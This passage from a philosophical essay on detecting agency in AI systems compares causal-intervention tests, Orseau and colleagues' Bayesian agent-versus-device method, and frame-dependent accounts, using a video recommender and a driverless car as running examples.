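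The number of agents can also depend on how much detail a model of the system includes. In a common reinforcement learning design, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues find two agents here, because the critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims to follow the critic's ratings. When they leave the critic out of the model, they find one agent that pursues reward. They consider both descriptions accurate.

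### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Instead of changing the world and watching for a response, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which kind of description best explains what a system has already done. Their proposal is a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance. A "device" description says which output follows each input. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. If the two kinds start out equally likely, then

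P(agent, given the behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>),

where *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible goals, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is its probability averaged over possible mechanisms. In one version, simpler descriptions count for more in these averages, and each extra bit of length halves a description's weight.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a curve and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo includes a network that picks moves without searching ahead. Describing the network's mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

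Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled the triangle either as a device, whose every move depended on its last move and the square in front of it, or as an agent, which headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The device model allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. Some paths fitted the device model better and others the agent model. A triangle that switched to another balloon could still count as an agent if it rarely did so.

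In a simplified version of the two-video example, suppose the recommender follows either the goal "get clicks" or the rule "always show the quarrel", and makes mistakes 10% of the time in either case. Before the swap, both would lead it to show the quarrel, so the probability that it is an agent stays at 50%. If it shows the documentary after it has had time to learn about the swap, the probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If it shows the documentary again, the probability rises to about 99%. If it shows the quarrel both times instead, the probability falls to about 1%.

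But a third candidate, the rule "show whichever video got more clicks lately", predicts the same choices as the goal and is about as short. The learning recommender then looks like the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues make this objection, saying that descriptions can't differ much in length when a system has only a few possible behaviours. They also object that the method uses only what a system actually did, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

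With millions of videos, the comparison would probably favour describing the ranking model by a goal, because "it tries to keep people watching" is short and describing the model itself would take a very long list of numbers. The same would be true of a frozen model, as it is of AlphaGo's network. A large frozen recommender could therefore be an agent by Orseau and colleagues' standard but not by Kenton and colleagues'.

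Orseau and colleagues also assume that someone has already decided what the system is. One could apply their method to the car alone or to the passenger and car together, and both would probably pass, since each has a goal by Dennett's standard. The method gives a probability for each but no reason to prefer one boundary to the other.

### Whether pursuing a goal is acting

A defender of the argument about users can accept all these results and still deny that pursuing a goal is the same as acting. They could draw on *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024), which distinguishes two views of agency. On what Dai calls the mechanistic view, an agent is something that can take in information and do things in the world, while on the volitional view, an agent makes decisions in accordance with its own desires. Dai thinks that AI systems may be agents in the mechanistic sense, but that the volitional view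 rules them out as ethical agents. The tests of Kenton and colleagues and of Orseau and colleagues detect agency only in the mechanistic sense.

This is a reasonable reply, but like Rehak's definition of agency, it makes the user irrelevant. Dai sees an AI system as the outcome of a political process in which many people's aims conflict, and also doesn't attribute the system's behaviour to its user.

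*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises another objection, that it is circular to infer agency from behaviour alone because systems with very different inner workings can behave alike. This objection is stronger against methods that only observe a system than against methods that experiment on it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who changes their treatments when a disease disappears from the population. The researchers simulated such changes in the population and used the simulated doctor's responses to work out how the diseases were causally related, even when the doctor adapted imperfectly. The way a system adapts can therefore show what it has learned about the world, but not whether it wants anything.

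Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues' definition. Their "functional agency" requires a system to act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They say a driverless car has this to some degree, because it models how steering and braking affect its position and adapts to road conditions, but a thermostat does not. They describe functional agency as autonomy in means and not in ends, with a human user setting the task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly separates the question of whether a system is an agent from the question of who has authority over it, which allows for "commanded" agents. Neither paper refutes the view that action requires more than this.

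### Whether the answer depends on the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can find an agent unless the observer first decides what to look for. They start from four conditions, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a "reference frame", a set of commitments the observer makes beforehand.

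The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on what the agent is doing. For example, a stick may count as part of the person holding it during some activities but not others. The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. A wall that falls over might seem to be doing something until the observer includes the wrecking ball. Goals are too easy to find, since one could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Observers may also disagree about what counts as adapting. One may count any change in output, while another says that a system which always gives the same output for the same input isn't adapting. If a recommender takes a viewer's recent clicks as an input, it may start showing her a documentary although its software hasn't changed. The first observer would say it has adapted, and the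 second would say it hasn't.

Abel and colleagues admit that they have no formal proof and that it is unclear how to choose a frame. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that if an outside agent has to draw the boundary, that agent needs a boundary too, and so on without end. This would be a serious problem if drawing a boundary made something an agent, but less so if observers only need a frame to measure agency that is already there. Abel and colleagues' wording allows both readings. The 2026 paper's solution is to require that an action's cause arise inside the system and not be triggered from outside. This might exclude the car, which waits for a request, but taken strictly it would also exclude a person who steps aside because someone is coming.

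Engineers sometimes draw the boundary around whatever is needed to carry out a task. According to *Physical AI* (2026), agency belongs to the complete loop through which a system acts, so software that only makes recommendations is a digital agent, not a physical one. A physical agent includes the equipment that carries out the action and the measurements used to evaluate it. The car's brakes, wheels and sensors are therefore part of the agent, along with its software. An object usually remains outside the agent even while a robot is holding it. By the same reasoning, a passenger asleep on the back seat would be outside, though someone at the wheel who could take over would be harder to leave out.

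If the choice of frame is arbitrary, the argument about users can't show that it is a mistake to call the car alone an agent, because in some frames the car is one. But opponents of that argument can't say that the car is an agent in every frame either, so frame-dependence is more a reason for both sides to be less confident than a reason to reject either position.

The choice may not be arbitrary, however. Someone walking forward inside a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but a railway inspector checking whether the train is going too fast has good reason to use the ground. Abel and colleagues suggest that people might choose frames by how much they help to predict or explain. If so, the best boundary depends on what needs explaining, as the answers to Anscombe's question did. The car alone is enough to explain the braking, but not the trip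 to the shop.
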